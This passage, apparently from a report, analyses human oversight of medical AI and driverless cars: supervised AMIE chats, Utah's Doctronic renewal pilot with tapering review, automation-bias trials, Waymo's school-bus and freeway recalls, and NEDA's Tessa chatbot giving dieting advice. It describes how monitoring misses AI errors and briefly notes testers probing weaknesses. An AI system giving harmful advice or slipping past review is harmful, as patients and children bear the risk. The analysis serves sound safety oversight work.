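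One hundred patients completed a conversation, and the supervisors stopped none of the conversations. If those patients were a random sample of similar people, the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The supervisors stepped in with remarks three times: once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. At least the first two remarks added something the supervisor thought the patient or the record still needed, which a rule about stopping dangerous conversations would not cover.

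The patients were at lower risk than the general public. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded people who were known to be pregnant or had booked about their mental health. This screening missed two people, who had to leave the study during the chat because they wanted to discuss concerns other than the reason on their chart, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health.

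The supervisors may have had no dangerous errors to catch, so the lack of stops also doesn't show how well they would have caught one. About ten of AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses did not include the final diagnosis, which the researchers established from records eight weeks later. A supervisor could hardly have known this at the time, and the patients were about to see a clinician anyway.

The clinician was meant to be a further check, but did not always read the transcript. In 16 of the 60 surveys completed after appointments, clinicians reported having had no chance to review AMIE's material beforehand.

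Live supervision makes sense for a first trial, but it would save little time as a permanent arrangement because a physician has to sit through each conversation. One supervisor could watch several chats at once, but would then face the problem Bainbridge described of watching for rare faults.

### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah is testing a system in which physicians gradually check less of the AI's work. In January 2026 the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

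A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a database for a more recent prescription, then asks the patient whether the drug is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it sends the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

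The review schedule comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, afterwards |

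Press accounts of this schedule differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. If they instead review 250 patients across all 190 drugs in the programme, and each patient renews one drug, the average is only 1.3 patients per drug. Common drugs would get many more, while the software might renew some others without a physician ever having checked how it handles them. Even the 1,250 patients in the first two phases would average fewer than seven per drug.

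Doctronic was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state had published results from the first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. Converted to 1,000 requests, they look like this:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
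| AI recommended renewal, the first physician wanted more information, and a second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician found it appropriate on the information gathered | 22 |
| AI escalated the case, and a physician agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated the case, and a physician thought it overcautious | 87 |

These figures correspond to a 91 percent agreement rate for recommended renewals, or 97 percent if approval from either physician is enough. The second figure is less informative because the second physician reviewed only cases the first had not approved, which could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer check would also send some of the approved renewals to a second physician, who might find problems that both the AI and the first physician had missed.

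The agreement rate can also overstate the AI's accuracy, because automation bias would lead reviewers to accept some of its errors. But a disagreement does not prove that the AI was wrong. In an earlier company study of 500 telehealth visits, Doctronic's AI and the clinician gave the same top diagnosis 81 percent of the time. When they differed, experts judged that the AI had performed better in 36.1 percent of cases.

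The state's own assessment is fairly positive. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. The state had also removed one drug from the programme and started an independent evaluation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that about three months into the pilot, officials had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although testers who tried to trick the system had found potential weaknesses.

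None of this supports the claim by Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz, quoted by Becker's, that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". A physician had to authorise every prescription during this period, and the published results don't compare the health of these patients with that of people who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

### What changes when the reviews taper off

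In phase one, a physician can stop a bad renewal before the patient gets the drug. From phase two onwards, the patient may already be taking it when the physician reviews the renewal. This delay is less dangerous than a delayed review of emergency advice, because many problems with a long-term medicine develop slowly, and a physician who finds a problem after two days can still call the patient. But a monthly review could come after someone has finished most of a 30-day supply.

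Sampling also misses most errors. If phase three produces questionable renewals at the same rate as the early results, 22 of the 720 renewals from every 1,000 requests would be questionable, and a 5 to 10 percent sample would include only one or two of them. The sample could still reveal a common fault in the software. Sampling more heavily from high-risk drugs, or from patients who take many medicines, would find more of the dangerous cases for the same work.

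A company also needs a clear standard for moving from one phase to the next. Without a number fixed in advance, it is easy to judge any result good enough. Utah requires Legion, another company in its programme, to reach more than 98 percent agreement in the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's review plan lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no pass mark, and Doctronic's early results would fail Legion's test by either way of counting. The two companies may handle different kinds of cases, though, so the same threshold might not suit both.

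On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and called on the state to suspend the pilot. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. Officials refused the next day, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every decision. That is a reasonable defence of phase one, but it does little to show that the later phases, which are the purpose of the experiment, would be safe.

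The state has since set up a working group with the board. It also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals, and by October 2026 the programme included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned about a related risk, "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes an accepted product without facing the same scrutiny again (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). Agreement rates from the first 250 patients would be weak evidence about a later version that runs on a different model.

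### Testing reviewers with deliberate errors

Researchers can measure how well reviewers notice errors by giving them advice known to be wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that did this with physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The trial compared physicians who saw erroneous recommendations from a language model with others who saw only error-free ones. The physicians could choose whether to use the advice.

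This comparison separates the effect of bad advice from the effect of having AI at all. If the researchers had compared physicians who saw errors with physicians who had no AI, good advice on some cases could have hidden the damage from bad advice on others.

According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, all the participants had already completed training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. This makes the trial a demanding test of automation bias, since these physicians knew that the software could be wrong. The trial can't show how much the training helped, because there was no untrained group. It was also small, with an enrolment of 50 in the protocol and 44 in a registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

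Companies could run a similar test on working reviewers by slipping a few wrong drafts into the queue, locked so that they cannot reach patients. If a team caught 35 out of 50, its true catch rate for that kind of error would probably be between about 56 and 81 percent. Unlike an agreement rate, this measure would fall if reviewers started approving everything. The planted errors would need to resemble real ones, including omissions, and be rare enough that reviewers did not expect them.

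### Changing what the reviewer sees

The same group in Pakistan designed a second trial to test a remedy, described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The remedy anchors physicians' expectations to the model's baseline accuracy and adds a colour-coded confidence signal to each case. The group planned to enrol 50 participants, according to the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences.

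Testing the two changes together cannot show which one matters. The colours can also direct attention away from a confident mistake. A signal based on how consistently the model answers would probably have marked ChatGPT Health's wrong advice on asthma as safe.

Google's researchers designed their review screen with ten physicians, who asked for the full transcript and the ability to edit each section. The design seems sensible, but every reviewer in the g-AMIE study used the same screen, so the results do not show how much it helped. Reviewers took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's notes than the human interviewers' notes, probably because g-AMIE's were wordier. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's notes by deleting the reasons for the diagnosis.

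A more direct way to reduce automation bias would be to ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. A physician might read the transcript, choose a level of urgency, and only then open the draft. The software could highlight any difference between the two judgements. This would take more time, which is a serious drawback when the main reason for using a draft is to save time.

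### When the AI checks the clinician

The clinician can also decide first and have the AI check for mistakes. The clinician talks to the patient, examines them and enters a diagnosis or treatment in the medical record. The software reads the record at set points and raises an alert if something seems wrong or missing. The clinician then decides whether to change anything.

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 24-hour medical centres in Nairobi, developed a tool of this kind called AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes its development. Penda's first system used fixed decision trees to give reminders about some common conditions, but it could not handle the variety of problems that clinicians saw every day. An early version based on a language model improved care somewhat. Penda concluded that the tool also had to step in at key decision points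 without producing so many alerts that clinicians would stop paying attention, and that Penda itself had to work with clinicians to increase use.

A made-up example shows why the number of alerts matters. Suppose clinicians make 100 significant errors in 1,000 visits. The software flags 60 of them but also raises false alarms in 180 of the other 900 visits, so only a quarter of its alerts are right. If clinicians act on 70 percent of the correct alerts, they fix 42 errors. If the false alarms annoy them so much that they act on only 30 percent, they fix 18. False alarms will also lead some clinicians to change a good decision. If this happens after 5 percent of the false alarms, it adds nine new errors, which would cancel half of the benefit when clinicians fix only 18.

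Automatic checking has an advantage over giving clinicians a chatbot, because clinicians don't have to suspect a mistake to get help. In a randomised trial in late 2023, access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic accuracy, according to HCPLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy*. Models have improved a lot since then, and AI did help physicians in a more recent study by Wu and colleagues.

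The reversed order also protects clinicians' independence, because they form a view before they see the software's. By then they have also asked questions that a chatbot might have left out. The main drawback is that every patient still needs a clinician. This order can make existing care safer, but it doesn't help someone who uses a chatbot at home because they can't get an appointment.

### Can review make things worse?

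The argument against review is that a less accurate reviewer will sometimes overrule a more accurate machine. The 13 diagnoses that got worse after editing are the most direct evidence of this. Whether review helps overall depends on how many errors the AI makes, how many the reviewer catches, and how often the reviewer turns a right answer into a wrong one.

The next table covers 1,000 cases. The reviewer catches 70 percent of the AI's dangerous errors but introduces an equally dangerous error in 1 percent of the cases the AI got right. Both percentages are invented.

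| AI's errors | Reviewer removes | Reviewer adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 9.5 | 24.5 |
| 20 | 14 | 9.8 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 7 | 9.9 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 10 | 11.5 |

With these figures, review helps as long as the AI makes more than about 14 dangerous errors in 1,000 cases. If the AI improves beyond that point, review adds more errors than it removes, even though the reviewer is no worse than before.

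Most AI systems tested on difficult cases are well above that level. Even the best system in Wu and colleagues' tests gave advice that could cause severe harm about twice as often. The crossover is more likely to come first in narrow tasks, such as renewing a stable prescription.

A service could also limit the harm from reviewers' mistakes by letting a single reviewer make advice more urgent but requiring a second opinion before anyone makes it less urgent. This would prevent one tired clinician from cancelling a correct trip to the emergency department, but it would also increase over-triage.

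### What a clinician can add

Besides correcting errors, one argument defenders make for review is accountability. Vedadi and colleagues point out that individual diagnoses and treatment plans are regulated activities, for which a licensed professional must remain responsible. In Utah, the agreement preserves patients' right to seek legal remedies from Doctronic, and the company has malpractice insurance that covers its AI. But Mello considers the contract unclear about the company's accountability if errors injure patients.

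Someone should be responsible for a bad decision, but making a reviewer responsible doesn't by itself improve the decision. A physician who has a minute to review each draft may be blamed for mistakes they had no realistic chance of finding. If a company sets the workload and designs the review screen, it should bear much of the liability.

Rare cases are a stronger reason for keeping a person involved. Testing an AI on 60 scenarios or 100 clinic patients can't show how it handles a problem that affects one patient in 10,000. A physician may never have seen the problem either, but can notice that something doesn't fit and ask a colleague.

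The most persuasive argument for clinician review is that a prescription renewal can reveal new health problems. The American College of Physicians, a professional body, notes that a request for more medicine can be a chance to discover that a patient's condition is getting worse. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash while renewing a prescription. A clinician would have to work out whether the drug was causing it.

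But this argument does not support review by a physician who only reads the chatbot's note, because that physician has no more information about the rash than the chatbot did. To learn more, the physician has to look at the medical record, question the patient or examine them. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records, and the state later listed better record requirements among its changes to the pilot.

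Clinicians' time is therefore probably better spent contacting some patients than skimming every draft. With g-AMIE, the reviewer can arrange a follow-up consultation instead of sending the message. In the study, reviewers declined to send g-AMIE's message in only four of the 60 cases, although its interviews had left out more than a third of the warning signs. In a real clinic, a reviewer who noticed such a gap could phone the patient and ask.

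## How failures are found after release

Errors that get past both the software and the people who check it have to be found in use. A television station, cameras on school buses and Waymo's own monitoring all picked up signs that the company's cars were driving past stopped school buses. Waymo updated every affected car within weeks, but the violations continued.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

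On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a school bus that was letting pupils off. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near the children and down the other side, past the extended stop arm. A local station aired video of a Waymo driving around a school bus that month, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

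NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's cars on 17 October. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), lists one incident, reported by the media, and no reports from the manufacturer. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that there had been other incidents.

Atlanta's school district counted six cases since May of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that Austin's district had heard nothing from its bus drivers, but reviewed its camera footage after an Atlanta case and found a series of violations. In one, a Waymo passed the bus while a pupil who had just crossed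 in front of the car was still in the road.

Every Austin school bus carries several cameras. When they record what looks like an illegal pass, the system sends the footage to a contractor, whose staff remove the clips that don't show an offence. The district's police review the rest and mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner. This check works even if the car's software detects no problem and nobody gets hurt.

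By mid-January 2026 the district had recorded 24 Waymo violations, out of more than 7,000 by all vehicles that school year (Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, said about 98 percent of those cited in the first semester had not received a second citation. Comparing Waymo with individual drivers is harsh, because a fleet meets far more school buses than one driver does. But a citation may change how one person drives, while a software error stays in every car until the company removes it.

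### The error in the software

Waymo designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, it released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could drive on because its software determined that it was blocking the bus, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA. The remedy made the cars prioritize staying stopped for a bus over getting out of its way.

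Unlike in the Tempe crash, where the software kept reclassifying what it had detected, the car here had recognised the bus and slowed or stopped for it. An alarm based on uncertain labels would probably not have helped, because the fault was in what the car did next.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the faulty software, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
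| 22 September | First event that Waymo later traces to the error |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks whether Waymo will file a recall |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

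Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known event, which had not led to a citation. In October, engineers studying a rise in such events found the cause, and the whole fleet had the fix eight weeks after the first event. The recall came later. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at school times, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. The safety board made its decision eight days later.

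The error does not explain every violation. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, but Atlanta's count begins in May. If the district's dates are right, at least one violation before that release had another cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the error, while Austin alone had documented 19 incidents by late November.

### Violations after the fix

The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it solved the problem. Waymo declined because it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. On 1 December, after Waymo's 20th citation, the district published its videos, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). Waymo said its November updates had made its cars better than human drivers at this task.

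More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January. The NTSB lists another reported incident on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route. The 12 January case was the one in which a remote agent wrongly answered "No" after the car had stopped. It does not show that the original error had returned, because a fix can remove one cause of a violation and leave others in place.

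The Austin figures don't clearly show whether the fix helped at first. Before it, Waymo's cars were committing about 1.5 violations a week there. At that rate, they would have committed about six in the roughly four school weeks between 2 December and 14 January. There were five known cases, but chance could easily account for the difference.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation, called a recall query, into whether a recall remedy had worked on 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as writing that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

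The majority of the incidents NHTSA counted could have come after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and NHTSA may have counted later incidents over a much longer period. The total number of incidents would help show whether the rate dropped, but NHTSA has marked it confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on a little-known blog that links to the filing.

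Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times). If that record is complete, it is good evidence of progress. Schools were open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, and Austin alone would have issued around 30 citations in that time at the old rate. But a citation requires a bus with a working camera, a reviewer who forwards the clip and police who act on it. Waymo's monitoring had already found one violation that nobody cited. A more useful figure would be the share of encounters with stopped buses in which a Waymo drove past illegally, and NHTSA asked for the number of encounters in December 2025.

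### What crash reports leave out

Since 2021, the federal Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. They must report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

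All of these duties apply only after a crash. A car that drives past a school bus without touching anyone may break the law in every state without triggering a report. NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), also distinguishes reportable crashes from other incidents in its request for video. Waymo had to send footage of the crash for incidents reportable under the order, and footage from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to at least 30 seconds after it for the rest.

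Once NHTSA has opened an investigation, it can demand almost any relevant information. In its letter to Waymo, the agency asks how the company first learned of each incident, what part remote assistance played and when a car may pass a stopped bus. A company that doesn't answer fully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day. A manufacturer must also report a safety defect once it decides that one exists, even if there has been no crash. But NHTSA needs some sign of a problem before it investigates, and in this case that came from a news report.

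Violations are valuable evidence because they are much more common than injuries. Suppose that one in every 1,000 illegal passes of a school bus injures a child. There would be a 98 percent chance of no injuries in 24 passes, and an injury would become more likely than not only after about 700. An agency that waited for crash reports could miss the pattern for years. Between 2014 and 2023, other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses in the United States, according to figures that NHTSA gave Fox 7 Austin.

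### Floods and closed freeway lanes

Waymo found several later faults without the help of a school district. The table sets them beside the school-bus case.

| Problem | Events behind the recall | First response | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 12 citations, September to November 2025 | Software update, with service continuing at school times | November 2025, now under review |
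| Flooded roads | One car, 20 April 2026 | Limits on where and when cars drive, from the same day | Not ready when Waymo filed the recall in May |
| Freeway construction zones | Six entries in Phoenix in April, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area in May | Limits on freeway driving | June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | Eleven events, 1 October to 9 November 2026 | Freeway driving halted nationwide | Not ready by late November |

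The flooded road was in San Antonio, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026). The car was empty and nobody was hurt. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but slowed down and kept going. That day Waymo began keeping its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

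Waymo's driverless cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones in Phoenix, and between the cones marking a closed lane in the Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars may have either failed to recognise the construction zones or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo resumed freeway trips on 25 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June.

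The cars were entering closed lanes again by October. In November, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country and filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

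A second recall filed the same day did follow a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction, but something then blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo finished updating its cars to address this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

In the school-bus and flood cases, and in some of the construction cases, the car detected the hazard but gave it too little weight, so better sensors would not fix the problem. A company can correct the car's priorities in software, but the right priorities depend on the scene, and each correction may create a new conflict. Keeping cars out of conditions where they fail is cruder but more dependable. The company also loses trips that way, which may be why Waymo readily accepted the restriction for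 floods but refused it for Austin's school hours.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo often responds to such failures by pointing to its crash record. At the time of the school-bus recall, it claimed 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By September 2026, it claimed 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes.

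*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, a peer-reviewed 2025 paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, compared crashes of Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel to those of human drivers in the same four urban areas. The human benchmark came from police-reported crashes, adjusted for the kinds of road Waymo uses and for injuries not reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or death. Because serious crashes are rare, the 95 percent confidence interval for the second figure was wide, from 39 to 99 percent.

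This is fairly strong evidence that people are less likely to be injured in a crash with a Waymo than with a typical human driver over the same distance. The researchers work for Waymo, but NPR notes that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that its cars are safer. The comparison doesn't measure how the cars behave around school buses, and a fleet with a very good average can still have a fault that will eventually hurt a child.

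Deaths are too rare for the same method to settle yet. If the true death rate is *d* per mile, the probability of driving *m* miles without a death is

P(no deaths) = e^(−*d* × *m*)

US roads have recently seen about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet that was only as safe as that average would have a 5 percent chance of driving about 250 million miles without a death, so a fleet would need to drive that far without one to show, at 95 percent confidence, that it is safer than average. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) with a slightly lower death rate and got 275 million miles.

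If some deaths do occur, the distance depends on how much safer the cars really are. The last three rows of the table give the miles needed for at least an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

| Fleet's death rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| No deaths at all | 250 million |
| 85% below the human rate | About 400 million |
| 50% below | About 1.7 billion |
| 20% below | About 12 billion |

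Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025. At a steady two million miles a week, it would have reached about 240 million by November 2026, and its fleet has grown since then. But the first row no longer applies, because Waymo cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in which a speeding driver hit a row of stopped vehicles. A fair comparison has to count such crashes for both Waymo and human drivers, no matter who caused them.

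The human rate may also be lower on the city streets where Waymo mostly drives. If it were half the national average, every distance in the table would double. Waymo changes its software while the miles accumulate, so a good record up to July 2025 could not have revealed an error that Waymo introduced in August.

### Tessa, a chatbot that gave dieting advice

A self-driving car that passes a school bus when it shouldn't does so in public, where a camera can record it. A medical chatbot's mistakes are harder for its maker to detect, because the advice appears on a private screen and any harm may follow days later, somewhere the maker can't observe. The user is often the person best placed to notice the mistake.

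The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to people worried about food and body image. Its failure came out after Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried it in May 2023, shortly before the charity's telephone helpline was due to close. Tessa suggested losing one to two pounds a week, counting calories and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. This is ordinary advice for many people who want to lose weight, but it can make an eating disorder worse.

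Maxwell described the exchange on Instagram. A NEDA official disputed her account, then withdrew the denial after seeing screenshots, and the charity took Tessa offline. The researchers who designed Tessa had given it prepared answers, partly to prevent this sort of reply. Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had since added generative AI to its question-and-answer feature. NEDA said it had not known about the change.

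As with Waymo's August release, the safety record from before an update did not apply to the product people used after it. NEDA's chief executive said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa without the charity seeing such comments. This is weak reassurance, because a person with an eating disorder may welcome dieting advice and is then unlikely to complain about it. Maxwell recognised the danger because she had had an eating disorder herself.

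### Who has to report harm from a chatbot

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days. Hospitals have similar duties, and patients and doctors can report voluntarily. But these duties apply only to medical devices, and whether software is a device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. If a company sells a general chatbot and its terms say the chatbot is not for diagnosis or treatment, the company can argue that it has no duty to report.

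Because there is no general duty to report, the evidence comes from several incomplete sources. A case report can describe the medical harm in detail, but it appears only if the patient mentions the chatbot and a doctor has the time and interest to write it up. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning never saw his conversation with the chatbot.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over the chatbot conversation and internal documents, but it starts from one side's account and may end in a private settlement. The Florida man's claim against OpenAI may reveal more about one exchange than a case report could, but it will not show how many similar exchanges ended well.

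Companies' logs contain nearly all the advice their chatbots give. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI used its logs to estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A company could search for dangerous triage advice in the same way. The logs would not show whether a patient followed the advice, or what happened afterwards, unless the patient later told the chatbot.

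Outside tests, such as the one of ChatGPT Health, can count wrong answers, but no real patient acts on them.

### Why there is no harm rate

Calculating a harm rate would require counting both the people harmed by following a chatbot's advice and the people who asked for it. OpenAI's figure of 40 million people a day gives some idea of how many people ask one product for advice. Nobody knows how many people are harmed, and published cases barely narrow the range of possible numbers.

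If advice from ChatGPT seriously harmed one in every million of those daily users, it would harm 40 people a day, or about 14,600 a year. At one in 100 million, it would still harm about 146 a year. A handful of case reports and lawsuits is compatible with either rate, and doctors would probably not recognise most of the cases. A stroke patient who arrives late at a hospital looks much the same whether they delayed because of a chatbot's advice, a relative's advice or their own hope that the symptoms would pass.

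A harm rate also needs a comparison. Waymo can compare its cars with police records of human drivers on similar roads, but there is no equivalent record of what people with chest pain do without a chatbot.

Researchers could start by asking chatbot users for permission to link their conversations to their medical records. The study would have to be large. If serious harm followed one in every 10,000 health conversations, researchers would find one case on average in a sample of 10,000, and would have about a 37 percent chance of finding none. In 300,000 conversations they would find about 30 cases on average, enough for a rough estimate. They would still need a comparison group to estimate how many of those users would have been harmed anyway.

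### US and European rules

The FDA has not required general-purpose chatbots to get its approval before they answer health questions. US law exempts some decision-support software from medical device rules, but only software for health professionals, and guidance that the FDA revised in January 2026 keeps that limit. A chatbot sold to patients specifically to diagnose or treat an illness can therefore fall under the device rules, while a general assistant that gives the same answer may not. When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, the agency had not authorised any.

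This arrangement depends heavily on how a company describes its product. Regulating by intended use makes sense for a thermometer, because few people use one for anything else, but it works poorly when millions of people use a product for a purpose the company disclaims in its terms of service.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a general duty. Its high-risk category includes systems that triage emergency patients and many AI-based medical devices. High-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, and the Act specifically mentions automation bias. Providers must report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or 10 days if someone has died.

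An amendment in July 2026 delayed these duties. The high-risk rules for listed uses, such as emergency triage, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

A general chatbot may fall outside the high-risk category because of its intended purpose. But since August 2025, the Act has separately required the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. This could in principle include a case where a chatbot persuaded a patient to stay at home. To report it, the company would first have to learn what happened to the patient, and then accept that its model contributed.
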